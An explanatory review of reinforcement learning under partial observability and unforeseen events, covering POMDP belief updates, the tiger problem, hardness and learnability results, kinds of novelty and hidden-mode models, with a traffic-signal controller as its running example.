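# Decision making by reinforcement learning agents under partial observability and unforeseen events: the core challenges

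## The decision problem: three stages and two sources of difficulty

Reinforcement learning builds decision-making systems by trial and error. The system, or agent, receives information about its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a number, the reward, that scores what followed. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The theory is simplest when the agent receives all the relevant information about its surroundings and those surroundings keep behaving as they did in training. Outside board games and some simulators, both conditions often fail. Sensors miss things and make errors (partial observability), and changes occur that neither the designers nor the training prepared the agent for (unforeseen events).

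A traffic signal controller can face both partial observability and an unforeseen event within a few seconds. *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (Ghanadbashi, 2024), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, describes a controller that aims to keep the waiting time of all vehicles as low as possible. It detects only the vehicles that carry a communication device, and its sensor data may be noisy. When an incident occurs and an ambulance has to get through a red light, the controller must detect the change, adopt a new aim, clearing the ambulance's path, and change the lights, all without delay.

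The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. In the traffic example, this includes each vehicle's position and speed, which light is green, and how long it has been green. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the controller, possibly with errors. Ghanadbashi gives the controller two actions, "Keep" the current phase of the lights or "Switch" it. The reward is the vehicles' total waiting time at one step minus the total at the next, so a fall from 300 seconds to 240 earns a reward of 60. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on the information it has, and training searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward over time.

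### The mathematical model

The Markov decision process, or MDP, covers the easier case in which the agent always knows the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple (an ordered list of parts) written (S, A, T, R):

- S is the set of possible states.
- A is the set of actions.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
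- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect straight away for taking action a in state s.

An MDP allows for chance. The controller need not know how many cars will arrive in the next five seconds, only how likely each number is, but it must know the current state. An MDP also assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Whether this holds depends partly on how the modeller defines the state. If drivers who have sat through two red lights start to behave differently, the state must include how long they have waited.

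The agent's task is to maximise expected reward over the long run. In the most common version, a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting in this way is equivalent to assuming that the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

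A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds two parts to the MDP, giving the tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). Ω is the set of observations the agent can receive. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′. The state still determines the rewards and what happens next, but the agent no longer sees it.

Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces partial observability to two sources, and the observation function can express both. Sensors may be noisy, so the same state can produce different readings. A detector that is right 80% of the time has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in its observation function. Several states may also produce the same reading because the sensor reaches only part of the environment. A traffic controller that receives signals only from connected vehicles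 cannot distinguish an empty side road from one with six unconnected cars, though the two may call for different actions.

Since the agent cannot know the state, it can keep a belief instead: a probability for every state, given everything it has observed and done. After each action a and observation o, it computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

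The bracketed term is the predicted probability of s′. It sums the chances of moving to s′ from each state the environment might have been in, weighted by the old belief. The factor O(s′, a, o) then corrects the prediction by raising the probability of states in which this observation was likely and lowering the rest. The divisor is the overall probability of the observation, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

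Suppose the controller puts the chance of a queue on the side road at 30% and keeps the main road green. Any queue will stay, and an empty side road has a 20% chance of gaining one, so the predicted chance of a queue is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. The detector, which is right 80% of the time, then reports a queue. The weight for "queue" is 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.352, and the weight for "no queue" is 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.112. Dividing the first weight by their sum gives a belief in a queue of about 76%. If the detector had reported an empty road, the belief would have dropped to about 16%.

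An agent in a POMDP needs no memory beyond a correctly computed belief because, as Kaelbling and colleagues note, more detail about its past actions and observations would not improve its knowledge of the current state. They also stress that, in general, every action in a POMDP both changes the world and gathers information. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time while it learns the way, and it also learns something if it drives into a dead end.

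The agent can compute the update only if it has the transition and observation functions, and the belief is only as accurate as those functions. The sum also includes only the states in S. If the real situation is not one of them, the formula still returns probabilities that add up to 1, but it assigns them all to wrong states.

### Three stages of a decision

Kaelbling and colleagues divide their agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. Ghanadbashi divides the decision into three stages: observation modelling (working out the situation), goal selection (deciding what to aim for) and action selection (deciding what to do). Partial observability and unforeseen events cause problems at every stage, though not the same problems.

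In observation modelling, missing and noisy data make observations ambiguous, which the thesis defines as several underlying states having a nonzero probability given the observation. Unforeseen events cause a different problem because they can make the agent's interpretation of its data outdated. On a normal day, receiving no data from a lane means that the lane is empty or that the cars in it are unconnected, but after a crash upstream it may mean that the road is closed.

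Partial observability makes goal selection harder because the agent must judge which goal is most relevant without being sure of the situation. If an ambulance has no transmitter, for example, the controller has no reason to change its goal. An unforeseen event may also leave the agent with no suitable goal on its list. Ghanadbashi's thesis gives the examples of an accident that closes roads and diverts traffic, so that goals based on historical patterns no longer fit, and a protest near the junction that none of the system's predefined rules covers. Ghanadbashi argues that the agent may have to generate a new goal in such cases.

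Under partial observability, the agent has to choose an action without knowing exactly where it is starting from or what the action will lead to. After an unforeseen event, its past experience may also be a poor guide. It then has to explore, trying actions to find out what they do, while still using what it knows to get good results. This takes longer when there are many actions to try. One junction with two actions is manageable. The thesis also simulates part of central Dublin with 29 signalled junctions, where a single controller choosing "Keep" or "Switch" at each would face 2²⁹ combinations, over 500 million, at every step. Ghanadbashi avoids this by giving each junction its own agent, but then no agent is in charge of the whole network.

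### Goals and rewards

The goal-selection stage makes sense only if a goal is different from a reward. In the thesis, a goal is the outcome the agent is trying to achieve, and the reward is a feedback signal indicating how well it is doing. An agent can maximise its reward without achieving its goal. For example, Ghanadbashi's basic reward adds up waiting time over all vehicles, so a second of delay counts the same for an ambulance as for a delivery van. A controller could therefore maximise this reward without giving the ambulance priority.

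Another traffic controller shows how a reward can differ from the goal it represents. In *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection*, Ducrocq and Farhi (2021) want to minimise the total travel time of everyone passing through a junction. Total travel time can't be measured at a single time step, so they reward the agent for keeping down a substitute, which they call total squared delay. Each vehicle contributes 1 − (v/v_max)², where v is its speed and v_max is the speed limit. They intend the square to encourage fairness by favouring many short delays over a few long ones. At any given moment, however, the formula as printed seems to do the opposite. Two cars at half the speed limit contribute 0.75 each, or 1.5 in all, while one stationary car and one at full speed contribute 1 in all. Ducrocq and Farhi warn that rewards are "difficult to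 transcribe mathematically without distorting the intended goal".

Partial observability also affects the reward in their design. The goal concerns all vehicles, so the reward takes all of them into account, including those the agent cannot detect. Only a simulator can provide this reward, so all training takes place in simulation, and the controller does not keep improving once it is deployed on a real street.

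Many agents have no separate goal stage. In a POMDP, the agent's only aim is to maximise expected discounted reward, so anything a person would describe as a change of goal has to come from the reward function and the belief. If the reward function penalised each second of an ambulance's delay a hundred times as heavily as another vehicle's, a good policy would clear the road once the belief in an ambulance rose high enough, and nothing inside the agent would correspond to "adopting a new goal". Ducrocq and Farhi's controller also has no goal stage. Its neural network takes in the observation and estimates how much future reward each phase of the lights would bring. Ghanadbashi's system adds an explicit goal stage, using an ontology (a formal description of the concepts in a domain and how they relate). Whether agents need such a stage has to be tested by experiment.

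### Four kinds of unforeseen event

"Unforeseen" can mean several things, and what an agent could do about an event depends on which meaning applies. In a formal account, Ghanadbashi marks certain transitions as unforeseen and says they are difficult because the agent may never have experienced the new state. This puts an ambulance that the agent's model allows for, but that has never appeared, in the same class as something the agent cannot describe.

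It is more useful to compare the event with the agent's model, meaning the states, actions and probabilities its design assumes, whether or not anyone has written them down as a POMDP. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, defined novelty this way, as a situation that violates assumptions in the agent's model of the external world, according to *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning. The same change can then be unforeseen for one agent and routine for another. *NovelGym* (2024), a software platform for such experiments, gives the example of an environment whose layout flips. An agent that navigates by assuming a fixed layout will struggle, while one that measures its surroundings with laser sensors may not. Relative to the agent's model, unforeseen events fall into four kinds.

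A rare outcome is one to which the model already gives a small probability. Ghanadbashi's controller has vehicle type among its state variables, so an ambulance is an unusual value of a variable it already tracks. Ambulances are therefore rare outcomes under this classification, although the thesis treats them as unforeseen. The belief update can handle them without modification. The policy is the more likely weakness, because training may have included too few ambulances for it to learn how to respond to them.

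A hidden shift is a change in a variable that the model contains but the agent cannot observe. Suppose the model includes a level of demand, either "ordinary" or "event day", and the probability of switching between them. When a football match ends and cars leave the stadium, no sensor reports "event day", but the controller can infer it from the arrivals, again using the usual belief update. The shift need not put anything unfamiliar on the road. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) points out more generally that a change in the probabilities of familiar things can count as novelty even when no new object appears.

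A rule change alters the transition or reward function while the states and actions stay the same. For example, after snow falls, a green light that used to clear ten cars clears six. *NovelGym* writes this as τ(s, a) ≠ τ′(s, a), where τ and τ′ are the transition rules before and after the change, so the same action in the same state now leads somewhere else. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) likewise allows for actions that remain in the agent's action set but have different effects. If the agent knows the form of the rule (so many cars per green light) and only the number is wrong, it can re-estimate the number from new data. Until then, its beliefs rest on a false model. Whether a change counts as a rule change or a hidden shift depends on which variables the designer put in the model. If the model had included road condition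 as a hidden variable, with snow as one of its values, the same snowfall would have been a hidden shift.

An unrepresentable event is one for which the model has no state, action or variable. For example, a protest march may fill the junction when the controller's state describes only vehicles and lights. No belief update can help, because no state in S corresponds to a crowd. The model may also lack an action it needs. The right response may be to turn every light red, but the controller has no such option. This condition is called unawareness. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) starts from the observation that a traditional MDP assumes the decision maker knows all the states and actions, whereas someone buying insurance may not be aware of every contingency, and someone playing a video game may not know every move.

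The ambulance can change category depending on what the controller observes. Ducrocq and Farhi's controller receives the positions and speeds of connected vehicles and the current signals, but not vehicle types. It represents a connected ambulance as an occupied cell in a grid, like any other connected vehicle, and cannot represent that it is an ambulance. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* uses the term "ignored novelty" for changes in the world that leave no trace in the agent's internal state.

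Researchers have also classified events in other ways. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) discusses a hierarchy based on what changes, which can be objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals or events. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* classifies events by their effect on the task, specifically whether the best solution becomes longer, becomes shorter, or stays the same length, as when a door needs a different key. Both classifications are useful for designing tests, but neither is enough to determine whether a given agent could cope, since a new object, for example, might fall into any of the four kinds above.

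### What proofs, experiments and records of use can show

The evidence on these difficulties comes in three forms. Of these, only a proof can show that a difficulty is unavoidable, because it covers every agent and environment that meets its assumptions, including agents nobody has built yet. However, many such proofs concern the worst case, and a proof cannot establish that a real junction meets its assumptions.

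Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. For example, one of Ghanadbashi's test scenarios hides the waiting times of half the vehicles. A researcher who holds the traffic and the training fixed can attribute any drop in performance to the missing information. But the researcher has to choose the "unforeseen" event in advance, so it is unforeseen only to the agent. Researchers will also tend to pick events that the simulator can produce.

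Records from systems in real use contain events that nobody chose, so they are the best check on whether the events experimenters choose are the ones that matter. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because several things usually go wrong at once, there is rarely a second junction with the same traffic and a different controller to compare, and what gets recorded depends on the operator.

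## Theory: what incomplete observation costs

Partial observability makes decisions harder even when nothing unforeseen happens, meaning that the environment's rules never change and the agent's model includes every possible state. The agent may earn less reward, because it must either give some up to gather information or act without that information. Good policies also become harder to compute, and an agent that has to learn the model's probabilities for itself may need vastly more attempts. A problem can be easy in one of these respects and close to impossible in another.

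### The tiger problem

The standard small example comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and produces a growl that comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

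At first the agent gives each door a 50% chance of hiding the tiger. Suppose it listens and hears a growl from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the correction step of the belief update matters. The weight for "tiger on the left" is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 and the weight for "tiger on the right" is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, so the agent now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. A second growl from the left raises this to 0.7225 ÷ (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. If the second growl had come from the right, the belief would have returned to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more growls the agent has heard from one side than from the other.

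If p is the belief that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p):

| Lead of left growls over right growls | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | about +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | about +9.4 |

After one growl, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, but it should not open a door yet, because a 15% chance of losing 100 outweighs an 85% chance of winning 10. An agent that tracked only the most likely state, and not its probability, would open a door too early.

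The right choice also depends on how many decisions are left. With one left, opening a door is better than listening once the belief passes 0.9. With two left, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should always listen first, however sure it is. Opening a door moves the tiger, so what the agent has heard no longer helps locate it, and its best last decision would be to listen, for a reward of −1. At a belief of 0.97, opening and then listening gives an expected total reward of about 5.7. Listening first, and then opening only if the growl matches the belief, gives about 6.6.

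When the problem continues indefinitely with discounted rewards, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. This takes 2.7 listens on average. Opening a door then yields an average reward of 6.7, so after subtracting 2.7 for listening, the agent earns about 4 per door, ignoring the discount. An agent that could see the tiger would earn 10. No amount of memory, computation or training can close this gap, because the policy already makes the best possible use of what the agent hears.

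The gap widens quickly as the sensor gets worse. If growls come from the correct side only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait for a lead of five, which takes about 15 listens on average, and it loses about 10 per door. It keeps opening doors only because it can't quit the problem and would lose even more by listening forever. It also needs more memory, because it must count up to a lead of five instead of two.

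### Acting on the latest observation alone

A memoryless policy chooses each action using only the current observation. This works very badly in the tiger problem because the agent can never act on more than one growl, and opening a door after one growl is worth at most −6.5. If the policy has no randomness, the best the agent can do is listen forever.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an even simpler example, with two states that look the same to the agent. The agent can take action A, which is correct in one state, or action B, which is correct in the other. The correct action earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action loses R and leaves the agent where it is.

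With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could see the state would earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. A memoryless agent without randomness has to choose the same action every time, since it always sees the same thing. At best it earns 1 on the first step, moves to the state where its action is wrong, and loses 1 on every step after that, for a total of −8. Choosing by coin flip does better, with an expected total of 0. An agent that remembers only its last action can alternate between A and B, so it makes at most one mistake, on the first step, and earns at least 8.

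The gap between −8 and 10 grows in proportion to R, so the loss from confusing just two states has no upper limit. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no general reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to get only slightly worse as observations get slightly less complete.

They also show that states that look the same can cause errors in learning. Many algorithms estimate the value of an observation by adding the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation. In one of their examples, two starting points lead to states that look the same. From one starting point the agent always goes on to receive a reward of 2, and from the other it does not. Because both lead to the same observation, the simplest algorithm of this type gives the two starting points the same value. If the task has a definite end, the agent can avoid this error by averaging the total reward over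 whole runs.

Littman proved that even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, as *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes. A fast method for solving every case would therefore also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. The best memoryless policy may also be useless. In an example from Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), an agent is trying to reach a printer, and every memoryless policy without randomness takes an infinite number of steps on average.

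However, these statements describe the worst case. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, and some learning algorithms are often good at finding them. When a task requires memory, the agent can store a few recent observations or use a neural network that learns what to remember.

### Planning with a known model

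Even an agent that remembers everything needs a plan that covers every series of observations it might receive, and the number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. A two-step plan for the tiger problem consists of a first action and then a second action for each of the two growls the agent might hear. With three actions available each time, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans. A four-step plan involves 15 such choices, giving over 14 million possible plans, and a five-step plan involves 31, giving over 600 trillion.

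Most plans are never worth using. Of the 27 two-step plans, only five are the best choice for at least one belief. Kaelbling and colleagues designed an algorithm that looks for the useful plans without listing the rest. Experiments they cite suggested that the algorithm was still impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations, although approximate methods found a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states.

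Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to decide whether any policy has an expected total reward of at least some target. They assumed that the planner knows all the probabilities and that the number of steps is no larger than the size of the problem's description. They proved that if the agent can see the state, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any PSPACE-complete problem, so the difficulty probably lies in the problem itself and not just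 in particular algorithms.

Planning is hard partly because the best policy may be too large to write down. Limiting the agent to policies with short descriptions helps, but planning remains hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this version in the class NP^PP, which includes all NP problems and is no harder than PSPACE, and probably easier. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard, because so many different sequences of events could follow.

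The problem becomes harder without a time limit. Suppose the agent has to reach one of several target states and may take as long as it likes. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that finding the highest probability of success any policy can achieve is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it correctly for every POMDP, even with unlimited computing time. No algorithm can reliably approximate this probability either. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, explain that no algorithm can always tell whether it is above two thirds or below one third.

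The proof builds on an older result about machines that change state at random as they read a string of letters. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some string gives it more than a given chance of ending in an accepting state. An agent whose observations carry no information is much like someone choosing the string, because it can only pick a sequence of actions.

The problem is undecidable even though good policies need only finite memory. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that policies with finite memory can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. A computer could therefore test larger and larger policies and keep the best one so far. It would never know when to stop, though, because it could not rule out that a still larger policy would do much better.

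Discounting removes much of this difficulty, since it makes the distant future almost irrelevant. In the tiger problem, no single reward or penalty is larger than 100, so with a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps can change the total by less than 1. A planner can ignore those later steps and still get a good approximation, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that looking further ahead can make it arbitrarily accurate. Only the exact question, whether the best total exceeds a particular threshold, remains undecidable. For a traffic controller that maximises discounted reward, the number of possible plans is therefore a bigger practical concern than undecidability.

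#### A class of problems that algorithms can solve

Researchers have also looked for types of POMDP in which this question, undecidable in general, can be answered. Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and the resulting observation. The next state may still be random, as long as the observation reveals it. The agent may start out uncertain, but the number of states it considers possible never grows, so once it knows the state, it can always keep track of it.

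For this class, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the best probability of success to any accuracy. They include the tiger problem in the class, which is correct if the game ends when the agent opens a door, but not for the 1998 version, where the tiger then moves at random and the next observation does not reveal where it went. The side road in the earlier traffic example falls outside the class for a similar reason, because a queue may form on an empty road and the controller cannot be sure from its unreliable detector whether one has.

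The guarantee is also far from a practical method, because the upper bound that Fijalkow and colleagues prove on the running time is triply exponential. They show that the problem is solvable in principle, but no one has shown this for POMDPs in general.

### Learning an unknown model

So far the agent has known all the probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn them by trial and error, which can be very slow even when planning would be trivial.

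The classic example works like a combination lock. At each step the agent presses one of several buttons, only one of which is correct. A single mistake puts it on a losing track for the rest of the attempt, but the losing track looks exactly like the winning one. At the end, the chance of a reward is slightly better than even on the winning track and even on the losing track. With 2 buttons and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and the agent learns essentially nothing about the others by trying one.

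*PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) uses a problem of this type to prove a lower bound on how many attempts learning takes. For any algorithm, there is a POMDP with K actions, H steps and only 2H states in which the algorithm needs on the order of K^H/ε² attempts to have more than a two-in-three chance of finding a policy within ε of the best. The ε² appears because the final reward is partly random, so the agent has to try the same sequence many times to tell a slightly better chance of reward from an even one.

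The lock is difficult only because the agent cannot see which track it is on. Someone who knew the model could read off the combination, and the agent would only need to remember how many steps it had taken. If the agent could see its track, each failed attempt would reveal the correct button at the step where it went wrong, and it would know the whole combination after at most 20 failures. Hiding that one bit raises the number of attempts needed from about 20 to at least the order of a million.

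#### When observations say enough about the state

The lock is an extreme case because its observations carry no information about which track the agent is on. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) identified a much weaker requirement than seeing the state. It calls a POMDP weakly revealing if different beliefs about the state always give different probabilities for the observations. A single observation may still be ambiguous, but enough readings would distinguish any two different mixtures of states.

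The condition uses a table with one column for each state, listing the probability of each observation in that state. The table's smallest singular value, which measures how easily an agent can distinguish mixtures of states from its observations, must be at least some positive number α. For an agent that listens for the tiger with 85% accuracy, the two columns are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85), and α is 0.7. It would fall to 0.3 at 65% accuracy and to zero at 50%, where listening would give no information about the tiger's location.

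If the condition holds, the number of attempts an agent needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions, observations and steps, and with 1/α, rather than exponentially as in the combination lock. Liu and colleagues also cover problems in which the agent needs several observations in a row to tell states apart, but there the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of that sequence. Their result limits how much experience the agent needs, but does not guarantee that a computer can process it quickly.

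In 2022, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi addressed the problem of computing time using a closely related condition called observability. It requires the observations predicted by any two beliefs to differ by at least a fixed fraction γ of the difference between the beliefs. (This γ is not the discount factor.) For the listening agent, the fraction is again 0.7.

Observability is useful because it lets the agent discard old information. Suppose two agents listen for the same tiger. One starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is on the left, and the other starts with 0.1. Once they have heard four more growls from the left than from the right, their beliefs are about 0.999 and 0.991, so their starting beliefs hardly matter. Researchers call this belief contraction. In an environment where it happens, an agent can estimate the state well from a window of recent actions and observations, and a planner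 no longer has to consider the whole history.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved that planning in observable POMDPs takes at most quasi-polynomial time, or roughly n^(log n) steps for a problem of size n. For n = 1,000 and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for the exponential 2ⁿ. This is a large improvement in theory, but 10³⁰ steps is still far too many for any computer.

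*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) extends the companion learning result to any window length L for which a form of belief contraction holds. With X possible observations and A possible actions, the running time grows roughly as the product XA raised to a multiple of L. This is manageable when a few recent observations are enough. But X counts every distinct observation, which for a robot with a camera means every possible image, so the guarantee is of little use there without further assumptions.

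*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) continues work on weakening these conditions, for example by considering problems with actions that are not full-rank. A full-rank action preserves differences between beliefs. Opening a door in the tiger problem is not full-rank, because afterwards the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, whatever the agent believed before.

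#### Letting the agent see the hidden state in training

Training often takes place in a simulator, where the whole state is available. Ducrocq and Farhi used this to include the delays of undetected cars in their traffic controller's reward. The learning algorithm can also use the state directly, provided that the finished policy works without it.

The benefit of access to the state in training is clearest in L-step decodable problems, where the last L observations and actions are always enough to identify the state. Song and colleagues cite an earlier result that, without this access, an agent with A available actions may need on the order of A^L attempts, which for 2 actions and 20 steps is again about a million. They also cite a 2024 algorithm by Cai and others that uses this access and needs only polynomially many attempts and polynomial computing time.

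Some problems remain hard even when the agent can see the full state during training. As Song and colleagues note, the agent must still find a policy that works without that access. This is at least as hard as planning with a known model, so the worst-case results on planning still apply.

Expert distillation is a popular way to use the hidden state. Developers first train an expert policy that sees the state, then train a second policy to imitate it using only the observations. This splits the task into learning to act and learning to see, and it has worked well for driving and for walking robots. The tiger problem shows how it can fail. An expert that sees the tiger never listens, because it already knows which door is safe, so the imitator gets no examples of listening. If the imitator has a 50–50 belief and copies what the expert would do in each case, it opens a door at random and loses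 45 on average.

Song and colleagues therefore studied tasks in which the agent does not have to take actions just to gather information. They measured the remaining uncertainty as 1 minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over the situations the agent meets. In the tiger problem, this would be 0.15 after one growl and 0.03 after two that agree. They proved that if this uncertainty, summed over all steps, is small, some policy that uses only the observations can do nearly as well as the expert.

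Whether the uncertainty stays small depends partly on how predictable the environment is. Song and colleagues analysed a model in which each observation identifies the state except for a small probability of error. When the state changes predictably, a few good observations are enough to determine it, and distillation is competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning. Random changes keep creating new uncertainty and can cause errors that further imitation cannot remove. Consistent with this, distillation became less competitive in their tests on simulated walking robots as they added noise to the motors. The imitator was sometimes better when the expert had trained with more noise than the real task contained.

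### How hard is a typical task?

The hardness results do not show that any particular task is hard. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford proved that for every algorithm there is a difficult POMDP, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm is likely to be fast on all POMDPs. But a designer needs to solve only one problem, or a family of similar ones, and few real tasks hide every mistake until the end; for example, a robot that takes a wrong turn usually sees a different corridor.

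The positive results do not show that a typical task is easy either. Each depends on a condition, and it can be difficult to check whether a real environment meets it because the state is hidden. Even in a simulator, it may be unclear whether the condition holds. Song and colleagues tested whether recent observations identified the state in three simulated walking tasks by training a network to predict the state from them. Errors persisted, especially in the early steps, which suggests that the tasks are not perfectly decodable, but they could not rule out that the network was not good enough.

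The traffic controller cannot tell from a single reading whether the side road is empty or holds six unconnected cars. Later readings can help, because if a connected car arrives and stops well short of the junction, its position suggests that something is in front of it. This may take a few seconds when most cars are connected, but when very few are, the six cars could wait a long time before the controller has any evidence of them, and a better learning algorithm would not help them.

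## Theory: events outside the agent's model

Theory is most useful when the agent's model already includes the possible changes, and least useful when the model has no state or action for what has happened.

### Change among known alternatives

*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 1999) proposed the hidden-mode MDP, in which the environment is always in one of a few modes. A lift controller, for example, faces one pattern of passengers in the morning rush, another in the evening and a third at quiet times. Each mode is an ordinary MDP with its own transition and reward functions, and all modes share the same states and actions. The mode changes at random, whatever the agent does. The agent sees the state but not the mode, so every change of mode is a hidden shift.

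Their example is a road with one lane blocked, where two traffic lights take turns letting cars through. In one mode, cars are waiting on the left with probability 0.3 and on the right with probability 0.1. Another mode swaps these probabilities, and in a third both are 0.3. Suppose the controller starts with equal belief in each mode and then sees cars on the left but none on the right. If the two sides are independent, the probability of this observation is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 in the left-heavy mode, 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 in the right-heavy mode and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the busy mode. Dividing each by their sum gives beliefs of about 49%, 13% and 38%.

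A hidden-mode MDP is a POMDP in which the hidden state is a pair, the mode and the visible state. Treating it as a general POMDP makes learning harder than necessary, because a general POMDP has a separate probability, under each action, of moving from any pair to any other or staying put. With M modes, N states and K actions, a general POMDP has M²N²K transition probabilities, while the hidden-mode model has N²MK + M². For the roadworks problem, with 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, the counts are 1,152 for the general POMDP and 393 for the hidden-mode model. In tests, Choi and colleagues found that an algorithm designed for hidden modes needed less data and less time than the general one. It could learn models with several hundred states and a few modes, which the general algorithm could not do in a reasonable time. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung,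 2001) then covers how to find a good policy.

An agent with such a model can reuse what it learned the last time a mode occurred, whereas one that keeps adjusting to recent data has to relearn it. But the designer must know the number of modes. Some assumption about how the environment changes is unavoidable, and Choi and colleagues call learning "an impossible task" if the changes have no regularity.

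Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, allow a much larger set of alternatives. They divide the state into variables, such as the friction and visibility a delivery rover encounters, and represent each possible change as altering the probabilities of particular variables. The agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) over the state s and the unknown change σ. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that for a fixed number of steps, the best achievable reward is still a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief, so its graph is made of flat pieces joined in a bowl shape. Many POMDP planning algorithms depend on this property and therefore still apply, although the worst-case difficulty of POMDP planning remains.

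The agent may never be able to identify the change, even with unlimited data. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads 75% of the time. Something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning every tail into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both explanations predict 75% heads, so the difference does not matter yet. But if the underlying coin later came up heads 90% of the time, the visible result would be 95% heads under the first explanation and 55% under the second.

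### Unknown rules as part of the hidden state

When there is no short list of modes, the agent can treat the transition probabilities themselves as hidden, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The hidden state then consists of the ordinary state and the unknown transition probabilities. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of transition probabilities it considers possible, and updates this belief after every transition it sees.

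This determines exactly when to explore. Suppose a traffic controller has a timing plan that clears the queue in 60% of cycles, and an untested plan whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Each cleared queue earns a reward of 1. The untested plan has an expected success rate of 50%, so with one cycle left the controller should use the familiar plan. With more cycles left, it can try the new plan and keep it only if it works. One success raises the new plan's expected rate to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. With three cycles left, trying the new plan first still gives a slightly lower expected total reward, 1.78 compared with 1.80. With four left, it gives a higher total, 2.43 compared with 2.40. The expected reward already includes the value of the information gained, so the controller doesn't need a separate rule for exploring.

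The drawback is that the exact optimal policy is intractable to compute in all but the simplest problems of this kind, as Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) note in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*.

### How a fully visible task becomes partially observable

Ghosh and colleagues use the same idea to explain why agents often fail in situations that differ only slightly from those in training. Their main example is a guessing game in which the agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. A correct guess ends the game. After a wrong guess, the agent receives a reward of −1 and tries again with the same picture. Nothing is hidden, because the picture determines the answer, so the best policy in training names the right item every time and needs no memory.

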